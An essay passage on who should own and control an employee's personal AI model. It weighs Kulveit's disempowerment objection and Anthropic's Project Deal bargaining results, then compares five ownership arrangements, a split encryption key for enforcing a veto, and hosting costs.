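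The main published objection to personal AI representatives is that everyone else will have them too. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) imagines a person suing a very large company. Today the company can hire better lawyers, but both sides rely on human brains, so a clever individual sometimes wins. If both sides use AI, the company can buy a stronger model and run it for longer. Kulveit also expects a company's agents to share information and follow one plan, while the representatives of a million people with different aims struggle to coordinate. Kulveit wants a state committed to empowering its citizens, and thinks personal representatives would help only at the margin.

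A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that while AI still needs a skilled user, corporate legal teams will get more out of it than ordinary people will. By the time AI no longer needs a skilled user, ordinary people may already have lost their power, and a representative can't bargain for someone who has nothing to offer. The commenter also expected governments and companies to take over any central system that supplied the representatives. Someone else replied that power is more divided than this, and that rival groups with good models would get in each other's way.

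Some experimental evidence supports the first part of Kulveit's argument. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, it secretly gave each person an even chance of having a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20.

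People didn't seem to notice the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a seven-point fairness scale, where 4 was even-handed, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

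The colleagues in the experiment traded ping-pong balls and a folding bike with money the company had given them, so we can't infer from the result how much a weaker model would cost the analyst in severance talks. The result does suggest that she might not notice the loss. Reading her representative's logs wouldn't help much if every step looked reasonable, and she would need to see what a stronger model could have got from the same starting point. The experiment also didn't test whether companies' agents coordinate better, which is the other half of Kulveit's argument.

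### Five arrangements compared

The bank and the analyst could settle on any of five arrangements:

- She holds the adapter and memory store herself, and runs them on an open base model.
- She owns the model but keeps it on a hosted service, in an account under her own name.
- The bank owns the model, and she can veto uses against her, uses of her name or voice, and new uses after she leaves.
- She owns the model and licenses it to the bank for a fixed period.
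- Trustees hold the rights and the keys for all forty analysts.

The table shows the results of the six tests from her point of view, assuming that each agreement gives her the usual rights and that the platform honors them.

| Arrangement | While she works at the bank | After she leaves | After the platform closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights held by her | Passes all six for her own copy, but none for a copy the bank has made | The same, if the bank lets her keep a version without its secrets | Passes all six if she can get the base model and afford a server |
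| Her account on a hosted service | Can instruct, refuse, stop and delete. Inspection and moving depend on the platform's logs and export tools | The same, unless she registered with her work email | Fails all six unless she exported the model in time |
| Bank's ownership with her veto | Can refuse, and can inspect enough to know what to refuse. The bank does the rest | Can refuse new uses. Deletion needs a separate promise | Has no model to control, and needs the veto to cover whatever the bank builds next |
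| Time-limited licence to the bank | Can inspect use and refuse anything outside the licence. The bank directs the work | Can stop and delete the model when the licence expires | Can move it only if someone kept a usable copy |
| Trustee control | Trustees inspect, refuse and stop for everyone. She and the bank direct the work | Trustees can delete her private adapter. A shared one needs retraining | Trustees can move it if they hold a copy and have money for hosting |

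The bank can hardly accept the arrangement in the first row, even though it looks best for her, because the bank can't inspect or stop a file on her laptop. If the bank has its own copy too, owning hers gives her no control over the one that might replace her.

A hosted account in her name still leaves the bank's secrets in a model she controls, and she keeps that control only as long as the service lasts. This arrangement suits a freelancer who trains a model on her own files much better than it suits a bank employee.

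The licence is more useful than the veto once she has left, because it ends unless she renews it. The contract alone can't stop the adapter from running after the end date, so the platform should store that date with the adapter, refuse to load the adapter afterwards, and notify her if anyone tries. The platform still can't block any copies the bank made elsewhere during the licence.

Splitting the encryption key could enforce the analyst's veto. The platform encrypts the adapter with a random key K, gives the analyst a random string K₁ of the same length, gives the bank K₂ = K ⊕ K₁, and destroys K. Here ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. Neither string alone reveals anything about K, but K₁ ⊕ K₂ restores it, so the bank can run the model only while the analyst agrees. For daily work, a trusted execution environment could receive her share automatically for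 the uses she has approved, restore the key, and discard it after each session.

This gives her more power than the veto she was promised, since she could hold up ordinary credit work by refusing to release her share of the key. The bank would reasonably want a trustee to hold a spare share in case she died, lost hers or withheld it in breach of the agreement. The divided key protects only this adapter and can't prevent the bank from training another on the same memos.

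Legal title doesn't solve that problem, or several others, in any of the five arrangements. An owner without logs doesn't know what to refuse. An owner whose memos were used to train a shared adapter can't withdraw them by deleting a file, and no owner can recall a draft from someone's inbox. If the base model disappears, the owner's adapter won't run. Most of these failures are easy to check for in advance. Once a year, the bank could revoke the access keys and time how long the model keeps acting, restore the exported files on a different host, and have an outsider search the backups for an adapter the bank was supposed to have deleted.

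Trustees have one practical advantage, which is that they can split the cost of hosting among many analysts. Suppose a server big enough for Kimi K2 Thinking rents for $24 an hour. If the trust spends all of the $40,000 a year it set aside for running costs on the server, it gets about 32 hours a week, slightly less than office hours. Schneider and colleagues cite software that serves thousands of adapters from a single base model, so one server could hold all forty analysts' adapters, at $1,000 a year each. An analyst who left the trust with her adapter and wanted the same hours on the same model would have to pay the full $40,000 a year herself.
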